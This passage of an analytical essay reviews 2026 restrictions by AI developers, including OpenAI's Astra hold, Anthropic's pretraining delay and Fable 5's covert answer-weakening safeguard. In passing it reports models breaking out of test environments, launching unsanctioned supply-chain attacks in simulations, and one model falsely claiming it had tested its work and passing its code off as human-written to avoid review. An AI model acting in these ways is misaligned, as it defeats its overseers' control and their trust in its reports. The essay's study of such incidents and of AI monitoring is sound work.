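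OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements for the training environment were by then in place. In mid-August the company had also wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead. The later post reports encouraging results for Astra itself, but does not explain what the smaller runs showed or how much evidence would have been enough.

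The same post, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was past the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and had turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless considered its safeguards good enough for a release, for several reasons:

- On a set of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol.
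- In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs. Astra never did.
- Monitors would check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and could stop a task.
- Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first, among them the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

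The first two results are large improvements, and the monitors provide some protection when the model's training fails. But OpenAI designed the tests itself, and it had worked especially hard on making Astra respect security restrictions. Such work can teach a model to avoid repeating the last accident without making it safe in general. AISI's simulations that month suggest something like this happened with Astra, which carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

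OpenAI began the phased release within days. A spokesperson put the total delay at "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI planned to widen access to the advanced cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue, once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse.

The episode is the best test so far of a safety framework under pressure. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt further development of any Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It deserves credit for slowing down when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. But it continued the work it considered secure, and it confirmed the classification and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. Outsiders learned a good deal about the safeguards but had no set standard for judging whether they were sufficient.

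### Anthropic's three measures of November

On 30 November Amodei disclosed three separate restrictions in one essay, and several news reports confused them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but the six weeks apply to training a model that does not exist yet. The headline of Eadicicco's report for CNN mentions only the pause in releases. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the measures.

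| Measure | What Anthropic held back | Stated purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for its next model | Better security for the model's parameters, and better alignment | From November to January at least |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |

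#### Pretraining

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks because it had decided they would need "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had in November. It may delay the start again if Amodei is not satisfied in January. This decision comes closest of any in 2026 to being justified by the speed of AI progress alone, as neither an incident nor a test result prompted it.

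Some readers doubted that the delay was real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretence. Anthropic also had more to lose from being caught, because it had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

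Anthropic's staffing changes are better evidence of its sincerity. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have announced a delay without reassigning them.

The delay has less effect than its six weeks suggest. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, and Lifland's group estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. That estimate is a fair objection to presenting the delay as a slowdown of AI, but a weaker one to Amodei's stated purpose of protecting the next model from theft and aligning it better. The delay's success depends mostly on what more than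 100 reassigned people accomplish by January.

#### General release

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches. This justification rests mainly on how capable the models were relative to their safeguards, although the speed of AI progress explains why the classifiers had fallen behind.

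On 9 November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 for all users and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes Fable's general availability to its strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. These releases seem inconsistent with the pause, but Amodei's essay appeared three weeks later and does not say when the pause began.

The pause may have begun after 9 November. It may also have begun earlier, if Anthropic did not count Fable 5.2, which it presented as an upgrade, as a new frontier model. Or Fable 5.2 may itself have been one of the delayed launches, though Amodei wrote as if the work on the classifiers was unfinished. In each case, Anthropic must have thought its classifiers were good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for a stronger model. This is consistent, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts may be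 acceptable for one model and unacceptable for a more dangerous one.

The pause therefore delayed customers' access to models that Anthropic has not named, but they kept Fable 5.2 and the rest of the company's existing models. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much customers lost from the delay.

#### Internal deployment

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued. Amodei did not name the model or give the length of the delay. He described the delay in the past tense, so it may be over.

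Amodei announced the trial of a 14-day waiting period in the same essay. This measure got the least press attention of the three, but it was the only one that directly limited what Anthropic's staff could do with a finished model. Both companies' incidents that summer had happened during training or testing, before any customer was involved.

### Google, Meta and xAI

No comparable delay at Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known, though they had some of the same reasons for one. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta disclosed in early August that a model under development had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations after similar incidents. Johnson also lists Google among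 the companies whose models escaped test environments that summer.

Google's case is more striking because its safety policy has the most explicit provision for speed. There is no public sign that Google has used this provision. According to Rojas, it kept updating its Gemini models throughout the year.

Leaders of several AI developers have endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI all agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours of its publication. Trent thinks that pacing protects the leading companies from competition. Agreeing required little of them, because the essay asked for action by the whole industry and committed none of them to a particular delay.

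Anthropic stopped some of its training in the summer and told the public only on 1 September, when most of it had resumed. Google or Meta may also have paused training without telling anyone. But a pause that nobody knows about can't reassure the public or encourage a competitor to follow, which are two of the purposes Amodei claims for Anthropic's restraint.

### Which restrictions came with a test for ending them?

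A restriction is easier to defend if whoever imposes it can explain what would end it. Otherwise the public can't tell whether a developer lifted it because the danger had passed or because a competitor had released a better model. The developers and the government did rather poorly at explaining what would end their restrictions.

| Restriction | Main reason | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
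| Mythos Preview | Level | Adequate safeguards for a public version |
| Fable 5's suspension | Level, after a jailbreak | A fix for the jailbreak and government approval |
| GPT-5.6's preview | Level | Government approval |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Incidents | Better monitoring and sandboxes, and manual review |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Incidents, level and speed | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment |
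| Astra's release | Level, after an incident | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Anthropic's pretraining | Speed | Satisfactory progress by January |
| Anthropic's general releases | Level, with safeguards behind | Classifiers that meet an internal standard |
| Anthropic's internal deployment | Level, with testing unfinished | More testing and stronger controls |

The suspension of Fable 5 had the most definite ending, because it concerned one technique and Anthropic could measure how often a classifier blocked it. But the 99% block rate became public only when the model returned, and nobody explained whether 95% would have been enough. Anthropic's release pause could end just as definitely. The company evidently has a standard for its classifiers, since it found that they fell short, and it could publish that standard without helping attackers much.

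The restriction that depends most on the speed of AI progress has the vaguest condition. Anthropic set a date for pretraining but reserved the right to change it. Outsiders can check the date, but it has no connection with the danger. If Anthropic starts in January, the public will know that Amodei was satisfied but will have little idea whether his judgment was sound.

This vagueness is partly unavoidable. A developer that restricts a model because of a measured ability can measure again after adding safeguards. If it restricts the model because progress is fast, it may have no dangerous result to reverse, and progress will probably still be fast when the restriction ends. It can still test its own preparation, such as how often its monitors catch misbehaviour that staff have planted, or whether hired attackers can steal a model's parameters.

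OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One was that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could make its models much more capable while staying below the limit.

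Amodei wants legislation to work in a similar way, by blocking the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because thresholds tied to safety reward companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the cap because he thinks decisions about which models are safe enough will always involve disputed judgments, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. Experience in 2026 partly supports him, as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a standard for its own safeguards before deciding that they were sufficient. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but somebody would still have to decide when to raise it.

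## Should a public model limit its help with building AI?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited how much the model would help customers develop a frontier language model. It again gave the pace of AI progress as its reason. The launch announcement listed three other restricted subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic disclosed the limit on AI development only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards.

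### A safeguard that users could not see

The limit covered requests aimed at frontier development. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model in training), distributed training infrastructure (the systems that spread one training run over many chips) and the design of chips for machine learning.

A biologist who set off one of Fable 5's classifiers was notified and got an answer from Opus 4.8. But an engineer who set off the new safeguard got no notice, and Fable 5 gave what looked like a normal answer but was worse than it could have given. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which lists three ways to weaken the answers. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before the model received it, add numbers called steering vectors to the model's internal activity to push its output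 in some direction, or fine-tune only a small part of the model.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That could still be a large share of those organisations' own requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more than the average, so the real share would have been lower. The 0.03% figure mostly reflects how few customers build frontier models, and is a poor measure of how much those few would lose.

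The passage didn't explain the secrecy, but the most likely reason is that it makes jailbreaks harder. Attackers often try many versions of a request and build on those that get through. With a visible notice, they can see which ones failed. They learn much less from each attempt if the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

But Anthropic used the hidden method for AI development, the restricted subject where resistance to jailbreaks matters least. A leaked answer about a training pipeline might save a rival a few hours, while one about a virus might contribute to a catastrophe. A safeguard against faster AI development can prevent most of the speedup even if some requests get through.

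### The reversal

Critics attacked the policy within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches open-weight models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned".

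Anthropic described weaker help, not planted errors, so "sabotage" is too strong a word. But users who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the problem was too hard for Fable 5 or the safeguard had interfered. A safety researcher measuring how well the model does AI research would have had the same difficulty. The method also resembled a danger in Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, which lists sabotaging research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model might raise the risk of catastrophe.

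Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, adds that requests are rerouted automatically in the company's apps. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

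In exchange, Anthropic accepted that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It didn't say how many more, and it dropped the 0.03% estimate from the revised passage without replacing it. The government's directive took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, so users had little time to see how much the rate had changed.

Even so, the exchange was probably good for users. A visible false positive does less harm than a hidden one, because a user who knows about it can rephrase the question, try another company's model or complain. Complaints also help Anthropic correct the classifier.

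The change answered most of the objection to secrecy. Lambert had asked in his original post why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and Anthropic then did so. He credited the company with acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust. Mowshowitz also considered the secrecy a serious mistake and noted that Anthropic had fixed it within 48 hours, but he did not object to the limit itself. Little changed for people who did, because anyone building a frontier model still could not get Fable 5's best help.

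It is unclear whether the limit on AI development still applies to Fable 5.2, the current version. At the model's launch in November, Anthropic said that strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allowed it to offer the model to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, differs only in having looser safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 referred to safeguards in high-risk domains "such as biology and cybersecurity". The limit is absent from all of these descriptions, but it was also absent from the June announcement, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped it.

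### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was concerned about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development" but was unsure how severe the risks were. It quoted its February risk report, which warned that other developers might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

In February, however, Anthropic was writing about the effects of its own work as a developer. It listed three ways in which this might speed up others:

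- Competitors might distil its models.
- They might obtain its secrets, or work out from its models how to improve their own.
- Its commercial success might attract investment to the whole industry, and its demand for chips might lead manufacturers to produce more of them.

The list does not include customers who ask a model for help with their research, but they are a plausible addition because that help becomes more valuable as models improve. However, Fable 5's launch also strengthened the third effect, since a model that beats every competitor on the major benchmarks is a very good advertisement for investing in AI. The limit on customers did nothing about this, and Anthropic could hardly have avoided it without giving up the launch.

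In the report, Anthropic was also undecided on whether faster AI development is bad, writing that this "isn't obvious". Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, safeguards and new laws, but it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. With faster progress, very advanced AI might also arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And it might arrive before chips become extremely plentiful, when the later stages of progress could be even faster.

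The clearest case of a restriction based on speed therefore depends on a premise that the developer held only tentatively. That uncertainty matters more here than for biological weapons, where nobody thinks helping attackers might reduce the danger. Some of the reasons on the other side do fit a limit on rivals, though. If Anthropic continues at full speed while developers in authoritarian countries lose some of Fable 5's help, the lead of democracies grows.

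### How much do models speed up AI development?

In June, the evidence that models were speeding up AI development was modest. In the original system card, Anthropic justified the limit partly by "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", a phrase it left out of the revised passage. Anthropic also concluded there that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. In one failure it described, the model falsely stated that it had tested a piece of work from end to end, and in another the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These findings make the effect sound smaller, but they don't contradict the reason for the limit, because a model can speed up research a good deal without doubling its pace.

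By November the evidence was stronger. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's employee surveys and its data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate of the speed-up fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times.

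These figures are for a company whose staff use its newest models, including some that nobody else has, and know how to apply them to the company's systems. A customer with Fable 5 would probably gain less. But if the reason for the limit was adequate in June, it is stronger now.

### Would the limit slow rivals down?

A developer who triggers the classifier loses only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. An Anthropic product manager told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other companies' frontier models. That advantage was useful but temporary, as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July. Large rivals also have their own models for research, so the limit probably slows smaller developers most, because they depend on models they can buy.

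Some of these developers may well have weak safeguards. Gray Swan found enormous differences even between large companies in its cheating tests. But careful and careless developers ask the same questions about distributed training, so a classifier that examines requests can't tell them apart and slows both equally.

A careless developer can also avoid the classifier. Much of the work of building a frontier model is ordinary software engineering, such as moving data between machines or finding out why a program runs slowly, so an engineer can split a forbidden project into pieces that look harmless. To catch those pieces, Anthropic would have to flag a lot of ordinary programming, and programmers are among its most important customers.

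The limit still has some use. If it removes half of the help that Fable 5 would give to careless developers, it removes roughly half of the resulting acceleration, though that acceleration was probably small to begin with.

### Howard's reverse policy

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, thinks the limit applies to the wrong people. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that Anthropic "has chosen the opposite of the safe path". In his view, Anthropic, the leading developer, lets itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tries, so the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows. Under the reverse policy, the leader would abstain from using its best model for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it.

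To compare the two, suppose the leading developer starts six months ahead of its rivals. Developers that use the leader's model for research progress at twice the old pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, and the others continue at the old pace. The table shows each developer's position after a year, measured in months of progress at the old pace from the rivals' starting point.

| Who uses the leader's model for AI research | Leader | Rivals | Frontier |
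|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Only the leader | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Everyone except the leader | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Nobody | 18 | 12 | 18 |

Anthropic's policy is closest to the second row. In that row, the frontier ends up where it would have been with no limit, while the leader's advantage grows from 6 months to 18. This supports Howard's criticism. A limit that applies only to developers who are behind can't slow the frontier directly, because they aren't advancing it.

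His alternative, in the third row, slows the frontier, but rivals catch up after six months and then overtake Anthropic, and they have no reason to abstain as well. If their safeguards are worse, Anthropic will have caused the outcome it was worried about. To work for longer, the policy would have to bind whichever developer is in front, and Anthropic can't impose that on others. The frontier moves most slowly if nobody uses the model for AI research, but neither side of this dispute asked for a restriction that broad.

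The numbers exaggerate the differences, since rivals have their own models and wouldn't fall all the way back to the old pace. The table also leaves out the best defence of Anthropic's policy: a leader with a bigger advantage can pause without losing its lead. If it were 18 months ahead of rivals moving at the old pace, it could pause for a year and still be six months ahead. If it were six months ahead of rivals moving at twice that pace, a three-month pause would use up its lead. Anthropic has promised to use a lead this way, by delaying a highly capable model when no competitor is close.

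The limit could slow frontier AI development indirectly if Anthropic used its advantage to wait. But Anthropic didn't commit to this in the passage that introduced the limit. Without such a commitment, outsiders can't count on Anthropic to use its larger lead for the delay that would justify it.

### What happens to safety research?

Howard's worry about power is partly about who gets to study AI. Lambert makes a related point about people who work on models outside the few leading companies. He writes that they are a small group but considers them crucial to keeping the technology safe, and he said he couldn't trust the best model in the world to help with his own work.

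Anthropic replied in the revised system card that its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. That may be true of research in general, but safety research is often close to the work the classifiers restrict. For example, to find out how a model develops a dangerous habit, researchers may need a pretraining pipeline so they can train a model with and without certain data and compare the results. A university's pipeline is far smaller than a frontier developer's, but a question about a bug in the code doesn't always reveal how many chips the code will run on.

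With the visible version, such a researcher gets help from Opus 4.8 instead. This is only an inconvenience, but it weakens the case for the limit. Anthropic's first reason for thinking acceleration might be dangerous was that it leaves less time for safety research. A limit that gains a little time but gives outside safety researchers worse tools may not help them get more research done.

A verification programme would reduce this problem. Anthropic already runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where organisations with a good purpose can apply to use Mythos. It could similarly admit safety researchers, and even rival developers whose safeguards match its own. This would fit the stated concern much better than limiting everyone. However, rivals would have to show Anthropic a lot about their safeguards and plans, and many would probably rather use another model.

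### Safety reason or commercial reason?

The limit also protects Anthropic's business, and many critics suspected that this was its real purpose. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The revised system card, in a heading, calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Little more than a week before the launch, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Lambert described the hidden limit as a tactic to entrench Anthropic's market position.

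Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the two motives usually lead to the same actions. The redactions in METR's November assessment are another example. METR reports that Anthropic described them as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would make those cuts whether it feared a race or wanted to keep its trade secrets.

The motives sometimes lead to different choices. A company that cared only about its lead would have had little reason to disclose a hidden safeguard, since users might never have noticed a small loss of quality. One that cared only about safety would have looked for a way to exempt careful developers and said what it would do about its own research. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard but did neither of the other two things when it introduced the limit. This looks like a mixture of motives, and Mowshowitz reads it the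 same way. He still thinks the limit is legitimate, because a company has every right not to help its competitors.

He is right about that, but a company that declines to help its competitors doesn't need to mention the pace of AI development. Anthropic did mention it, and so asked the public to accept the limit as a safety measure. Dean Ball objected to the effect on other safety measures, writing that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. That damage doesn't depend on what Anthropic intended. Some readers also doubted Anthropic's November pretraining delay, even though that restriction fell on Anthropic itself.

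## What do restrictions and delays cost?

Restricting a model can make the public suspicious, but it also has more direct drawbacks, which affect different people. Developers use computing power for monitoring, and they can measure how much. Delays can also deprive patients of drugs that nobody has invented yet, and those patients will never know what they missed.

### Harmless questions

Fable 5's first biology classifier was deliberately broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while staff refined the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 answered it normally within a day or so.

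Interconnects quotes Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. That can be true even if one profession can hardly use the model. For example, if professional biologists accounted for 200 of 10,000 sessions, and the safeguards interrupted 90% of their sessions and 2% of everyone else's, 376 sessions would involve a fallback. That is less than 4% of the total, even though the biologists would have lost nearly all of their access.

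In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and doctors also got more help with clinical work. But Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If professional researchers made 15% of the requests that originally fell back, Anthropic could have achieved the 85% cut while still sending all of those researchers' requests to the weaker model.

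These requests are hard to sort because good and bad uses can look the same. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against.

When a question goes to a fallback model, the user loses only the difference between the two models. That difference grows with each new release unless the fallback model improves as well. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on a test of scientific work by AI agents. The difference is within the margin of error, so a scientist whose question went to Opus 5 in August may have lost little. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, well above Opus 5.

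The loss may be large in molecular design. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory that wants five working proteins would have to make and test about 10 designs instead of 33 to 50. But at launch only a limited set of vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic planned to admit more scientists and partners abroad later. According to Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, the current public version, many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to less capable models.

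Broad classifiers usually disrupt public use far less than withdrawing the model does. If use is steady and the classifiers divert 5% of sessions to a weaker model, they would take 380 days to divert as many sessions as the 19-day suspension in June did.

### Defenders inside and outside the programmes

The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity, where people search for flaws in the same way whether they want to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

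Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing benefited most from early access. They could use Mythos Preview from April. Everyone else waited until June for Fable 5, and until September for permission to search for software flaws with Anthropic's best public model. That gave the partners a lead of nearly five months in searching for flaws. Fable 5.1 still passes some defensive jobs to Opus models. One is penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weak points.

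Outsiders shared some of the partners' gains. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even without access to Mythos. These updates don't fix software an organisation wrote itself, mistakes in its network setup, or old equipment that no longer gets updates. Outsiders also had weaker models to work with in the meantime.

The length of the wait matters because attackers are catching up. If open-weight models matched Mythos Preview after the usual four to seven months, attackers could have a comparable model at about the same time as other defenders. The head start would then have protected mainly the partners and the users of their software.

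OpenAI made a similar case in April in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which argues against confining such models to a very small number of partners, because attackers won't wait. It proposes tiers of access instead, with stricter vetting for more powerful abilities. OpenAI also acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run these models, and planned to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. Permission to use the best model would be of little use to these organisations without someone to operate it, which weakens the case for general release but supports admitting many more security firms.

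By September OpenAI had become more restrictive itself. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted this would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. The decision fits the tiers OpenAI had proposed, since Astra was far more dangerous than the models of April. But it also shows how quickly a developer can lower the number of partners it considers reasonable when the model is its own.

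Ordinary people probably lose the least from restrictions and delays. OpenAI reported in April that users sent ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something was a scam. A model doesn't need to be able to break into a browser to answer those questions.

### Computing power, delays and customers

Safeguards require computing power. OpenAI's monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated in August that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

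If a company has a fixed number of chips and monitors all its inference at that rate, it can do about 17% less inference than before. A company whose computing power doubles every year would make up the loss in about three months. In September OpenAI extended the monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

Other safeguards are getting cheaper. *Understanding AI* reports that the filtering system Anthropic introduced this year catches more harmful requests than its predecessor at a much lower cost. Falling costs let a developer add protection without slowing down, which bears on whether fast AI progress justifies restricting a model.

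False alarms also take up researchers' time. If OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive, they are supposed to pause the work.

The delays after the Hugging Face attack probably cost more than the monitoring. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Not all of this cost came from caution, because OpenAI would have had to repair much of its security after a break-in anyway. It also got better research systems in return.

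Safeguards can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguard interventions. Safeguards can lower test scores too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes an independent test in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The pass rate was only 17.6% on the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may have been harder anyway, but a customer choosing between models sees only the overall pass rate.

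Commercial pressure of this kind has helped by giving Anthropic a strong reason to reduce false positives. Sessions in Anthropic's coding tool had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The danger is that customers push only for looser safeguards, because they notice every false positive and almost never notice an attack that a classifier stopped.

### Medicine that arrives later

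The greatest harm that restrictions and delays could cause is that people die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped to find. In one of the boldest forecasts, Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this might include the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. The forecast assumes AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most relevant fields.

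Even if he is right, a year's delay to AI would make each cure arrive a year later, not set medicine back ten years. The harm would be the deaths that the cure would have prevented in that year. It could be smaller if AI-designed drugs end up queuing for approval, as Amodei fears, because inventing them six weeks later may then not delay treatment at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI were going to end all death, and Anthropic's pretraining delay postponed that by a full six weeks, the delay would cause about 7 million deaths. Neither assumption is realistic, and if Lifland's estimate of two or three days also holds for beneficial capabilities, the number would be far lower.

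### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but the patient will die without it. He considers only people alive now and asks what would give them the longest and best lives.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it increases life expectancy if

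(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. This is a break-even point for life expectancy and not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even point would be 33%.

In practice, the choice is usually when to build superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The table gives some results, with and without a 3% discount rate, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future.

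| Yearly fall in risk | 20% starting risk, no discount | 20% starting risk, 3% discount | 50% starting risk, no discount | 50% starting risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never build |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

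A rough rule explains most of these numbers. Waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies during the year and misses benefits they would otherwise have had. People with an average of 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth in the first year, the work removes 2 percentage points. The loss from deaths that year is about the same, 2.5% of the 80% chance of success, so the best delay is short. If the risk halves in a year, the work removes 10 points and waiting is clearly better.

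The same rule can be applied to the delays of 2026, at least as an illustration. On Bostrom's assumptions, a six-week delay to superintelligence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. If the real delay is two or three days, a reduction of about 0.02 points is enough. That is a small reduction to expect from a company that moves more than 100 people into safety work, though nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

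In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. This supports holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did with Astra, more than it supports delaying pretraining. He also warns that a pause can backfire. For example, a pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

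Bostrom's result depends mostly on the assumption that only existing people count. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from existing, so for someone who cares about them, the loss would be much greater than a few decades of life for each person now alive. Bostrom says he left this perspective for later work and that a full judgment would have to include other factors. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

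### Jones's price for growth

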